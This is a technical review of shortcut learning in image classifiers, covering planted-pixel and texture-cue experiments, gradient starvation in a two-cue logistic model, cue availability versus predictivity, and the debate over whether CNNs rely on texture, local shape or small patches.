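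*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) notes that simple linear models can recognise many of the alterations that people use to protect images, so a simple model might find such cues even when we don't know what they are. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (Dagaev, Roads and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a hard recognition problem is unlikely to have a trivial solution. If a very small network classifies an image correctly with high confidence, the image probably contains a shortcut.

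The experiments covered all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. One cue was a line of three pixels in the top left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. Another was a faint noise mask spread over the whole image. In each experiment, only 30% of the training images contained a cue, but it always indicated the correct class.

After ordinary training, a ResNet-56 was very accurate on congruent images, where every cue matched the class, and did badly on incongruent ones, where every cue came from the other class. The network had to learn about the objects to classify the 70% of training images without a cue, but it followed the cue whenever there was one, which is the best possible rule on the training data.

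Malhotra and colleagues had tried something similar, adding their pixel to 90% of the training images. VGG-16 then scored about 70% on images without the pixel, compared with about 90% after normal training. Some of this drop may come from having fewer useful examples rather than from following the pixel. A marked image yields hardly any gradient once the network has learned to use the pixel, which left only about 5,000 unmarked images to learn objects from. Training another network on just those 5,000 images would show how much of the drop this explains.

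Dagaev and colleagues reduced the influence of the marked images. Their small network has four 3-by-3 filters and a fully connected layer, with no ReLU in between, so it can only compute weighted sums of pixels. If the small network gives the correct class a probability *p*, the image receives the weight 1 − *p* when the large network trains. An image with *p* = 0.98 counts a twentieth as much as one with *p* = 0.6. Trained with these weights, the ResNet-56 was about equally accurate on congruent, incongruent and unmarked images.

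The first network had to be small. Using only its weights, a simple classifier correctly detected whether an image contained a cue 91.5% of the time for the coloured line and 90.4% for the noise. With weights from a second ResNet-56, accuracy was 70.0% for both. Always answering "no cue" would be just as accurate, so those weights were useless for finding the cues. A large network presumably learns images with and without cues equally well.

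The method needs unmarked images, so it would probably not have helped in Malhotra and colleagues' main experiments, where every photograph contained the cue. It also penalises objects that are easy to tell apart without a shortcut. Dagaev and colleagues found smaller benefits for easy pairs of classes, such as frogs and ships, perhaps because the small network had learned legitimate features of them.

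The same difficulty affects their second proposal, to treat a high score from a small network as a warning about the whole dataset. On handwritten digits with a colour for each class, their simplest network scored 97.0%, close to ResNet-56's 99.9%. But it also scored 90.8% on ordinary digits, so the high score was only a weak warning. The warning was much clearer on small photographs in 200 classes, where giving each class its own artistic style raised the small network's accuracy from 8.5% to 70.1%.

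### Whether other architectures resist better

In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added a white square of 4 by 4 pixels to images, at a different position for each class. They compared convolutional networks, fully connected networks (multilayer perceptrons) and vision transformers on digits, clothing, house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs. All scored almost perfectly with the square present. They measured reliance on the square by how many percentage points of accuracy a network lost without it. Convolutional networks lost the least and transformers the most, and higher learning rates made the drop larger for every type.

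This measure favours architectures that are good at the original task. The fully connected network in Ivan's experiments scored 59.3% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, against 88.9% for the convolutional one. If both scored 100% with a planted square, removing it would lower their scores by at least 41 and 11 points respectively, even if each had learned as much as it could about the objects. A fairer measure would compare each network with a copy trained on clean images.

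A follow-up by Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, contradicts itself about transformers, which process an image as a set of patches and normally receive a code for each patch's position. According to the opening summary, transformers without these codes ignore the objects most, but in the results, transformers with the codes are the most susceptible and those without them are about as susceptible as convolutional networks. The results are easier to believe for this cue, since a network that cannot tell where a patch is should have trouble using its position.

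Other experiments do not support a fixed ranking of architectures. Two compact transformers trained on Wu and colleagues' one-pixel images scored 18.0% and 18.2% on clean images, slightly better than ResNet-18 but worse than LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, which scored 22.2%. In Park and colleagues' task with four textured shapes, a small transformer classified 3.8% of conflict images correctly, compared with 5.6% for the convolutional network. On conflict images of textured digits, a small attention-based network scored 48.0% and a convolutional one only 3.2%. The type of cue and the details of training seem to matter at least as much as the architecture.

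### From planted cues to natural ones

The planted-pixel experiment shows that nothing in a standard convolutional network makes it prefer an object's shape over any other cue that predicts the label. It does not show how often ordinary photographs contain a comparable cue. Malhotra and Bowers suspect that they do, and cite an attack that fooled networks trained on unaltered photographs by changing one pixel in a test image. They infer that the pixel must have matched an accidental correlation in the training data. This doesn't follow, because the attackers searched each image for a pixel that would cause an error, and such a search can succeed wherever a network is overly sensitive, whether or not that pixel ever predicted a label.

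Natural cues are also unlikely to be as reliable as planted ones, which are perfectly tied to the label, usually appear in every image, and stay in roughly the same place. Relaxing these conditions in the experiments above raised clean accuracy considerably, to 71.2% when RandAugment distorted the images and to 85.3% when the pixel moved around.

There is some reason to think the mechanism still carries over. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses a simplified network whose training error splits into independent components. Each component shrinks in proportion to e^(−*ηλt*), where *t* is the training time, *η* is the learning rate and *λ* is a number specific to the component. If one *λ* is ten times another, the faster component has shrunk by 65% by the time the slower one has shrunk by 10%. In this model, *λ* is larger for features shared by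 large groups of similar images.

They then checked which parts of an image the fast components depend on in a small convolutional network. For digits with a patch planted in the corner, the components depended on the patch. They also tested CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognise blonde hair. There the components depended more on the edges of the face and the background than on the hair. The portraits contain a cue that nobody planted, since most of the blonde people in them are women. Cues strong enough to replace the object entirely may still be rare in ordinary photographs. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) looked for classes that networks recognise from a few frequencies alone, and at a strict threshold it found only one, window screens.

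## When the easier cue is the less reliable one

The planted pixel predicted the label perfectly, so relying on it caused no errors in training. A network's behavior is less obvious when the easy cue is sometimes wrong and a harder one is right more often. If training simply found the best predictor, the network would rely on the harder cue. To test this, researchers have to vary two properties separately. Predictivity is how reliably a cue indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily a network can extract the cue, whatever its predictivity.

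### Setting predictivity and availability independently

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built datasets in which they could set how reliable and how easy each cue was. Each example starts as two numbers, a core value and a shortcut value. Each number comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred at +*μ* for one class and −*μ* for the other. A number's predictivity is how often its sign, which is the best guess at the class from that number alone, is right. A *μ* of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and 1.04 gives 85%. In most experiments the core value's predictivity was 90% and the shortcut value's was lower. The two values had a correlation of 0.6 within each class.

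The network never receives these two numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers:

*x* = *α*ₛ*z*ₛ*w*ₛ + *α*꜀*z*꜀*w*꜀

Here *z*ₛ and *z*꜀ are the shortcut and core values, and each *w* is a random direction in the 100-dimensional space. Raising the amplification *α*ₛ makes the shortcut a larger part of the input but no more informative. The researchers also varied availability by "nesting", which passes a value through the layers of a random network, so that recovering the value requires undoing those layers.

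Because neither value is perfect, some use of the shortcut is justified. With predictivities of 90% and 85%, the best possible classifier gives the core value about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut and is right 90.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the core value alone. If the shortcut's predictivity were only about 78%, the best classifier would ignore it. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with the best classifier. They test both on 900 evenly spaced combinations of the two values and measure how closely the answers follow the sign of each value. The difference, called reliance, is −1 for a classifier that uses only the core value and +1 for one that uses only the shortcut. Then

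shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier

A positive bias means the network overuses the shortcut, but it may still use the core value more than the shortcut. In the example above, the best classifier has a reliance of about −0.67, so a network would need a bias of more than 0.67 to follow the shortcut more than the core value.

Hermann and colleagues found that when the core and shortcut values were equally predictive, a fully connected network with eight layers relied more on whichever was more amplified. When the shortcut was amplified enough, the network relied more on it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a larger bias toward the shortcut. Linear networks had little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce one. Nesting the core value more deeply than the shortcut also increased the bias.

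Some of these experiments amplified the shortcut 64 times as much as the core, which is extreme, but much smaller differences mattered in images. The researchers drew a circle and a square at random positions, and the colour of each encoded one of the two values. The square covered 400 pixels, or 0.8% of the image, and the circle covered up to five times as many. A ResNet-18 overused the circle when it was larger than the square. When the circle was four times as large, this happened even if its colour was the less reliable cue.

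### Birds and backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. They kept the predictivity of the bird type at 99% and varied that of the background. As the background became more predictive, accuracy improved on images where bird and background agreed and fell steeply where they conflicted. A statistically ideal classifier's accuracy would have changed much less. They found a similar result with celebrity portraits, where the label was "attractive" and the competing cue was smiling.

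The ideal classifier is a demanding standard because it presumably starts from the correct type of bird. A network trained on 1,200 images has to recognise the bird from its pixels and will often be unsure. Using the background is reasonable in those cases, so the gap may partly reflect poor bird recognition.

The researchers' changes to the backgrounds are more convincing. They removed parts of the background, turned it grey, blurred it or added noise, without changing how often it matched the bird. Accuracy on the conflicting images generally rose. It also rose when they trained only the final layer of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The change in availability must have affected how the networks used the background, because its predictivity stayed the same.

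### Two cues in a logistic model

A model with only two weights shows how training comes to favor an easy cue and what could reverse that. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1. Cue 1, *x*₁, is +5 or −5, and cue 2, *x*₂, is +1 or −1. The model's score is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and its loss is ln(1 + *e*^(−*m*)), where the margin *m* is the score multiplied by *y*. Both weights start at zero.

Suppose first that both cues always agree with the label. Then *yx* is (5, 1) for every example, and every gradient step moves the weights in that direction. After any amount of training, the weights are 5*c* and *c* for some number *c*. Cue 1 contributes 5*c* × 5 = 25*c* to the margin and cue 2 contributes *c*, so cue 1 accounts for 25/26 of the margin, or 96%. The amplitude counts twice because it increases both the weight and the input it multiplies. In a conflict test, the score is 24*c* in favour of cue 1.

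The model has still learned something about cue 2. When it gives the correct class a probability of 99%, the margin is 4.6, of which cue 2 contributes 0.18. Without cue 1, the model would still predict the right class, but with a probability of only 54%. If both cues had an amplitude of 1, cue 2 would contribute 2.3 to the same margin.

This is a simple case of gradient starvation. Once the model predicts confidently from cue 1, little gradient remains for learning cue 2. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines it formally: one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second.

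Now suppose that cue 1 is right in only 90% of examples and cue 2 is always right. At zero weights, the loss pulls on each weight with half the average of *y* times the cue:

- cue 1: ½ × 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2
- cue 2: ½ × 1 = 0.5

Cue 1, the less reliable cue, initially receives a gradient four times as large as cue 2's. After the first step, the model is right on the 90% of examples where the cues agree and wrong on all the examples where they disagree. Cue 1 soon gains enough weight to reduce the gradient for cue 2 from 0.5 to about 0.18, but the examples where the cues disagree keep that gradient from falling to zero. As the other examples contribute less to the gradient, these exceptions bring *w*₁ back down.

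With a learning rate of 0.01, cue 2 overtakes cue 1 after about 1,000 steps. Accuracy in the conflict test then jumps from 0% to 100%. Until then, accuracy on ordinary data stays at exactly 90%, so a rule that stops training when accuracy stalls could easily stop too soon. The loss would be a better guide, since it keeps falling.

With further training, the model approaches the maximum-margin solution, which is the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Here that solution is *w*₁ = 0 and *w*₂ = 1, because any weight on cue 1 would reduce the margin of either the exceptions or the other examples. The approach is extremely slow because cue 1's contribution settles at ln 3 (about 1.1), while cue 2's grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Cue 2's contribution takes about ten million steps to reach ten times cue 1's.

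Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed almost the same model and proved that the ratio declines in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is training time, and declines more slowly when the unreliable cue is more predictive. To test the effect in real networks, they made two copies of each image, one with a matching cue and one with a conflicting cue, and duplicated the matching images until there were ten for every conflicting one. Duplicates do not change the maximum-margin solution, but the networks still relied more on the cue, for both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

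### When a network can memorise the exceptions

The two-weight model has to use cue 2 to classify the exceptions, but a larger model may be able to memorise them instead. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, gave a linear model a cue with amplitude 10 that was right 90% of the time, a cue with amplitude 1 that was always right, and 298 columns of random noise. After 50,000 passes through 1,000 examples, the model classified all the training data correctly. On test data where the stronger cue was right only 10% of the time, the model's accuracy was below 40%.

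The model had used the noise to fit the exceptions. With many columns, a weighted sum of the noise can raise the scores of about 100 particular examples without changing the other 900 very much. Puli and colleagues prove that with enough noise columns and a strong enough shortcut, even the maximum-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the perfect cue, so longer training would not remove this reliance. Their experiment alone could not establish this, because 50,000 passes might be too few.

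Nagarajan and colleagues identify a related problem in real images. Classifying more images generally takes larger weights, so a model can keep its total weight lower by classifying the majority with a shortcut and using the remaining features only for the few exceptions.

Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in synthetic data. Their networks could use either one simple cue that predicted the label 95% of the time or many complicated cues that were always right. The networks reached 98% to 99.9% accuracy in training but only about 95% on new data, and randomising the simple cue reduced accuracy to chance. They had apparently memorised most of the training examples where the simple cue was wrong, even though they could learn the complicated cues perfectly when the simple one was absent.

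*Gradient Starvation* proposes a remedy called spectral decoupling, which discourages very confident scores by adding a penalty proportional to the square of the score. On the blond-hair task with celebrity portraits, where blond men made up less than 1% of the training images, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 40.4% to 83.2%. Average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%, and the method needed four separately tuned settings.

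The same paper reports an improvement from 23.7% to 68.4% on coloured digits, but that test does not show a network relying on the less reliable cue. The dataset's designers deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a digit's shape matched its label only 75% of the time, while its colour matched 80% or 90% of the time.

In the two-cue model, the penalty would help only if a cue sometimes disagrees with the label. Otherwise, every gradient still points along (5, 1), however the loss depends on the score.

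### Why Hermann's linear models were nearly unbiased

The two-cue model is linear and favours the stronger cue by 25 to 1, yet Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear networks. Part of the difference comes from the loss. They trained with squared error, which does not reward ever larger scores. In the two-cue model with 10% exceptions and half the squared error as the loss, the unreliable cue disappears much faster:

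| Event, at a learning rate of 0.01 | Logistic loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Cue 2 overtakes cue 1 | about 1,000 steps | about 160 steps |
| Cue 1 contributes a tenth as much as cue 2 | about 10 million steps | about 620 steps |

The data contain many examples where the two cues disagree. A linear model trained with squared error on such data has one best solution, and amplifying a cue only shrinks the weight that cue needs. When two cues agree perfectly, many solutions fit equally well, and the initial weights and the cues' amplitudes determine which one training finds.

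Hermann and colleagues also prove a theorem that linear networks have no availability bias, but this sounds stronger than it is. They approximate a very wide network by a kernel, a function that measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. In their approximation for linear networks, the learned function is proportional to

*a*₁²*μ*₁*z*₁ + *a*₂²*μ*₂*z*₂

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the amplitudes. With amplitudes of 5 and 1 and equal predictivity, the first cue again gets 25 times the weight. The theorem counts this as unbiased because it measures how the function's shape changes when a feature is rescaled. In this approximation the linear network has only one possible shape, so rescaling cannot change it.

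For ReLU networks, their theory predicts greater sensitivity to the cue with the larger product of amplitude and *μ*. To match a cue with 90% predictivity, one with 85% would need only 1.24 times the amplitude. However, the difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative, so the theory predicts the direction of the bias but does not show that the bias is large enough to matter.

The theory also assumes that examples within a class vary very little. Lim and colleagues show that linear networks can be biased without this assumption, even with squared error. For example, four clusters of images might have centres at right angles to one another, all at distance 1 from the origin. Two clusters contain 45% of the images each, and the other two contain 5% each. If the variance in every direction is 0.1, the best linear model gives the centre of a large cluster a score of 0.45/(0.1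 + 0.45) = 0.82, where the target is 1. The centre of a small cluster gets only 0.05/(0.1 + 0.05) = 0.33. With a variance of 0.001, both scores are above 0.98. Since the amplitudes are equal, the large clusters' advantage comes from how common they are.

This also limits what penalising confident scores can achieve. Lim and colleagues prove that as the penalty becomes very strong, a linear model's decision boundary approaches the one that squared error would produce. That boundary can still favour the larger clusters.

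### Which of several perfect cues wins

Researchers can also make all the cues equally predictive, so that only availability determines which one a network prefers. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) did this with dSprites, a set of simple shapes on a black background. In the training images, colour, size, shape and orientation all indicated the same one of three classes. The networks were then tested on all combinations of the cues to measure how often their answers matched the class each cue indicated. A network that used only one cue would match it 100% of the time and each of the others 33%.

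A fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer all relied almost entirely on colour. The ResNet also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left out colour, size became the dominant cue. In a two-class task with photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age all indicated the same class, the networks relied most on ethnicity and least on age. None of these cues alone explained the networks' perfect accuracy on images like those in training, so the faces probably contained another, unlabelled cue.

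Scimeca and colleagues attribute the order in which networks prefer cues to how many weight settings make a network use each one. They trained networks to use a particular cue, changed the weights by a random amount and trained them again on images where all the cues indicated the same label. Networks that started with colour kept using it even after large changes, while those that started with another cue tended to switch to colour. The loss also rose more gently around the colour solutions. Along a path of low-loss solutions from colour to orientation, most of the networks used colour.

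One measure of a cue's complexity is the size of the smallest ResNet that can learn it. This was about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape, and even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This ranking matches the order of preference. But the measure depends on the type of network, so it shows which cues are simple for a ResNet rather than simple in general. Also, the theory that simple rules occupy more of the weight space concerns randomly chosen weights, not weights found by gradient descent.

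The order also has a more concrete explanation. The histogram of a dSprites image shows the object's colour and, to a large extent, its size, because a larger object covers more of the black background. A network could therefore learn both from statistics that stay the same when the pixels are shuffled, whereas shape and orientation depend on how the pixels are arranged.

Shah and colleagues measure a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify the data as well as possible from that cue alone. This measure doesn't depend on a particular network. A cue that is high for one class and low for the other needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands, called slabs, the boundary needs four. Networks used a cue that needed only one piece even when the data also contained 249 five-slab cues, all of them perfectly predictive.

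Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations use partly synthetic data because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition. We can count the cuts needed to separate classes using a single number, but it's much less clear how many cuts separate cars from trucks.

### A texture that is right some of the time

Park and colleagues varied predictivity in small steps with their textured CIFAR-10 photographs. The table shows how often their simple classifiers, and two whole convolutional networks, followed the object or the texture when the two conflicted:

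| Texture matches object | Information about the label | Simple classifiers: object / texture | Whole networks: object / texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 bits | 56.9% / 4.9% | 30.5% / 6.8% |
| 25% | 0.13 bits | 55.2% / 9.9% | 24.3% / 29.0% |
| 50% | 0.74 bits | 50.8% / 18.3% | 15.4% / 55.8% |
| 75% | 1.72 bits | 44.9% / 29.3% | 8.8% / 74.7% |
| 100% | 3.32 bits | 11.4% / 85.5% | 0.0% / 100.0% |

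At a match rate of 25%, the texture carries only 4% of the information needed to name the class, yet the whole networks followed it more often than the object. The object is the more reliable cue only if a network can recognise it, and with random textures these networks recognised only 30.5% of the objects. A texture that was right 25% of the time was therefore nearly as useful to them.

The simple classifiers changed most when the share of training images whose texture matched the object rose from 75% to 100%, which removed the last exceptions. This fits the logistic model, in which exceptions provide the gradient for the better cue. Degrading the images did not have the same effect as making the texture less reliable. Classifiers trained on degraded images whose texture always matched the object were right on only 5.6% of conflict images.

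Park and colleagues' main hypothesis is that the texture's reliability early in training matters most. In their task with four textured shapes, a convolutional network that first trained on randomly matched textures classified 81.2% of conflict images correctly, compared with 5.6% after ordinary training. On digits, a network that started with a match rate of 25% scored 63.3% after one pass through texture-biased images, while one that started at 100% scored 3.2%. On CIFAR-10 photographs, however, one such pass removed almost all of the benefit.

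Gradient starvation may explain the difference. A network that already recognises nearly all the shapes has little loss left, so a new cue gets little gradient. The CIFAR-10 networks still had plenty of loss for the texture to reduce. Gradient starvation cannot fully explain it, though, because a VGG-16 that recognised nearly 90% of ordinary photographs still switched to relying on a planted pixel.

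### Comparing the explanations

The next table compares four common explanations for why one cue wins:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Result that fits | Result that does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy function | The cue with the simpler rule wins, whatever its size | Shah and colleagues: a 95% cue with one cut beats perfect seven-slab cues | Hermann and colleagues: a larger circle beats a square with the same kind of rule |
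| Large gradient | Making a cue larger increases its use | Hermann and colleagues: amplification and object size | Hermann and colleagues: linear networks end up with little bias |
| Early reliability | A cue that is unreliable at first stays weak | Park and colleagues: textured shapes | Park and colleagues: CIFAR-10 after one pass |
| Architecture | Different networks choose different cues | Hermann and colleagues: depth and ReLU increase bias | Scimeca and colleagues: colour wins in three architectures |

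A large initial gradient explains the most, because it accounts directly for the effect of a cue's size and also covers many cases where the cue's function is easy. Suppose one class has the value 0 on a three-slab cue and the other has −1 or +1 equally often. The label multiplied by the cue then averages zero, so a linear model gets no initial gradient from the cue, however large it is. Shah and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer can ignore the three-slab cue even when that cue separates the classes by a much wider margin than the simple cue does. Comparing amplitudes alone would predict that the network uses the three-slab cue.

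Lim and colleagues combine size and simplicity in one measure of availability, which is how well a cue's labels line up with the directions that a network learns fastest. For two uncorrelated cues with amplitudes of 5 and 1 in a linear model, availability is 0.999 and 0.04. In a fully connected network, availability rose as they enlarged a planted patch from 1 by 1 to 7 by 7 pixels. It was also higher for the shortcuts than for the true labels in Waterbirds and celebrity portraits. This last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because they identified the shortcuts from trained networks' answers and then measured availability in networks of the same kind.

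Whether the advantage lasts depends on whether the data contain exceptions, whether the network can memorise them, and which loss it uses, rather than on the initial gradient. Hermann and colleagues found a bias towards the easier cue in nonlinear networks trained with squared error, so the vanishing gradient of cross-entropy cannot be the only cause. Architecture appears to affect the strength of the preference more than which cue is preferred, although the three networks that all preferred colour were tested on cues of very unequal difficulty.

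The optimiser may matter as well. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, treat training examples as players that push the network towards either the shortcut or the core feature. In their model, gradient descent on the full dataset favours the shortcut, while the randomness of small batches favours the core feature. When they trained networks on coloured digits, the networks learned the colours before the digits, and smaller batches reduced the shortcut bias. But the theory assumes that the network already has separate parts for the two features, so it does not apply when a shortcut is so available that no part for the core feature ever develops.

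Repeating the dSprites experiment with colours of varying strength would directly test whether simplicity or gradient size better explains the preference for colour. Making the colours almost identical would weaken the colour cue's gradient but leave its rule just as simple. If the networks still relied on colour until they could barely tell the colours apart, simplicity would be the better explanation. If they relied on shape well before that point, gradient size would matter more.

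## Object photographs: patches, texture and local shape

With coloured circles and planted pixels, researchers could decide in advance how reliable and how easy each cue would be. Nobody controlled these properties in ImageNet's photographs, where an animal's outline, fur, colour and grassy background each predict the label to some unknown degree. Researchers have argued since 2018 about which of these cues convolutional networks use, and the two best-known papers on the question have contradictory titles.

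### Recognising objects from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well a network can perform without relating distant parts of a picture. They built BagNet, the kind of network that later revealed the short line ends in the closed-contour images. They replaced many of the 3-by-3 filters in a ResNet-50 with filters one pixel wide, which combine feature maps without enlarging the receptive field. Each unit in the last convolutional layer therefore responds only to a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels across, depending on the version.

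BagNet computes 2,048 features for each patch, and a linear layer converts them into a score for each class. The score for the whole image is the average over all *N* patches:

score of class *c* = (1/*N*) × (score of *c* in patch 1 + … + score of *c* in patch *N*)

A patch contributes the same amount wherever it lies and whatever surrounds it. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five unconnected wheels would therefore get a higher bicycle score than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

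The table shows how often the correct class was among the five classes a network scored highest. The figures for BagNet-9 and ResNet-50 come from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*.

| Network | Patch width in pixels | Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 | 70.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 80.5% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 87.6% |
| ResNet-50 | no such limit | 92.9% |

BagNet-17 is about as accurate as AlexNet, and the best older methods that counted local features reached about 75%. The gap to ResNet-50 is wider when only the top answer counts. By that measure, Kim and colleagues found 64.2% accuracy for BagNet-33 and 76.1% for ResNet-50.

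Because the score is a sum, Brendel and Bethge could identify which patches contributed most. BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the photograph. It recognised flamingos by their beaks and bridegrooms by the place where the suit meets the neck. Some of these cues have nothing to do with the object, but few are textures in the everyday sense; a beak, for example, is a small shape.

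BagNet's accuracy shows that small patches are nearly enough for ImageNet. As the closed-contour experiment showed, this doesn't establish whether an ordinary network relies on them. To test this, Brendel and Bethge rebuilt photographs so that they kept roughly the same Gram matrices. A Gram matrix records, for each pair of feature maps, the product of the two maps averaged over all positions, so it preserves which small patterns occur together but not where they occur. People find many of the rebuilt images hard to recognise, yet VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The test favours VGG-16, because the method matches features of that type of network and is known not to work with ResNets.

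They also masked parts of an image, first separately and then together. If a network only adds up evidence from each part, the effects of masking the parts separately should sum to the effect of masking them together. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for parts more than 30 pixels apart, but in deeper networks the parts interacted more. BagNet is therefore a better model of VGG-16 than of the deeper networks that replaced it.

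### A cat with elephant skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* tested ordinary networks with images whose shape and texture cues conflict. The researchers collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and keyboard, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. They used style transfer to combine object photographs with texture pictures, adjusting each image's pixels until its feature maps resembled those of the photograph and its Gram matrices resembled those of the texture picture. One resulting image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

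They made five images for each of the 16 × 16 combinations, or 1,280 in all, and left out the 80 in which both cues came from the same category. The score is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias excludes answers that match neither cue. People, who saw each image for a fifth of a second, had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet's was 42.9%, GoogLeNet's 31.2%, ResNet-50's 22.1% and VGG-16's 17.2%. All four networks had correctly classified every original object and texture, so they could recognise both cues, at least when each appeared in its own picture.

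Repainting all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings tests whether a network's preference for texture comes from its architecture or its data, because texture no longer predicts the class in the repainted images. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, so the convolutional architecture does not force a network to prefer texture.

The researchers also trained BagNets on the stylised images. The table gives top-5 accuracies:

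| Network | Trained and tested on photographs | Trained on photographs, tested on stylised images | Trained and tested on stylised images | Trained on stylised images, tested on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture" concludes that stylising removes local texture cues and forces a network to connect distant parts of the image. Stylising does remove many local cues, but BagNet-33, which sees only small patches, still reaches a top-5 accuracy on stylised images about a hundred times the 0.5% expected from guessing. The patches must still contain a good deal of information about the object.

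### The case against a texture bias

Burgert and colleagues argue that the conflict images favoured texture over shape. Style transfer copies more than texture, so an image meant to have the texture of chairs also contains pieces of chairs, with their contours and colours. The transferred style also fills the background, which gives the texture class many more pixels than the shape class. A network that averages evidence over the whole image will lean towards texture for that reason alone. Finally, the human participants answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

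The icons can only have affected the human score, and people kept a substantial shape bias even when the researchers told them to go by texture. The objection about the background is more serious. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, masked the texture outside the object and found that shape bias rose substantially across 86 networks. The increase was about as large as that from training on stylised images, although the networks had not changed.

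For their own removal tests, Burgert and colleagues took 800 photographs from the same 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 classified with the highest confidence, and suppressed one cue at a time:

- For global shape, they cut the image into 3 by 3 tiles and shuffled them.
- For local shape, they did the same with 6 by 6 tiles.
- For texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges.
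- For colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people and 12 networks classified the results. This time the people chose from written category names. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained:

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
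| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP (a transformer trained on images with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and that better training can reduce this reliance. The two ResNet-50s are good evidence for the effect of training because they share an architecture. The modern recipe trains for much longer and distorts and mixes the training images. Elaborate training doesn't guarantee an improvement, though, since EfficientNet also had it and did worse than the basic ResNet-50 on images without local shape.

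The percentages depend on the choice of images and on the scoring. An answer counted only if the network gave it a probability above 50%. When the researchers instead took the most probable category, the basic ResNet-50 kept 36% without local shape rather than 28%. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it kept an average of 24% without local shape and 62% without texture, compared with 80% without texture on the selected photographs.

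### What shuffled tiles remove

The two tile sizes disrupt shape at different scales. In a 3 by 3 grid, each tile is about 75 pixels wide, so an ear or a wheel often fits inside one, but the outline of the whole object is lost. In a 6 by 6 grid, each tile is about 37 pixels wide, so the cuts also go through ears and wheels, while fur and other fine patterns stay recognisable. The further loss of accuracy from the 3 by 3 grid to the 6 by 6 grid should therefore measure how much the network needs local shape.

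But smaller tiles also cut through larger textures, such as a group of leopard spots. We can calculate how many of BagNet's patches would survive. An image 224 pixels wide has 225 − *q* horizontal positions for a patch of width *q*. If we cut the image into *g* tiles across, the patch lies entirely inside one tile in 224 − *g*(*q* − 1) of those positions. The surviving share of patches is the square of the ratio, because the same holds vertically:

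| Patch width | Patches intact with 3 by 3 tiles | Patches intact with 6 by 6 tiles |
|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 86% | 66% |
| 17 pixels | 72% | 38% |
| 33 pixels | 44% | 3% |

BagNet-33 doesn't use the arrangement of its patches, but shuffling a 6 by 6 grid of image tiles would still damage 97% of those patches. The large drop in ResNet-50's accuracy therefore shows that it needs intact regions wider than a few pixels, but not whether it uses them to detect a part's outline or a coarse texture.

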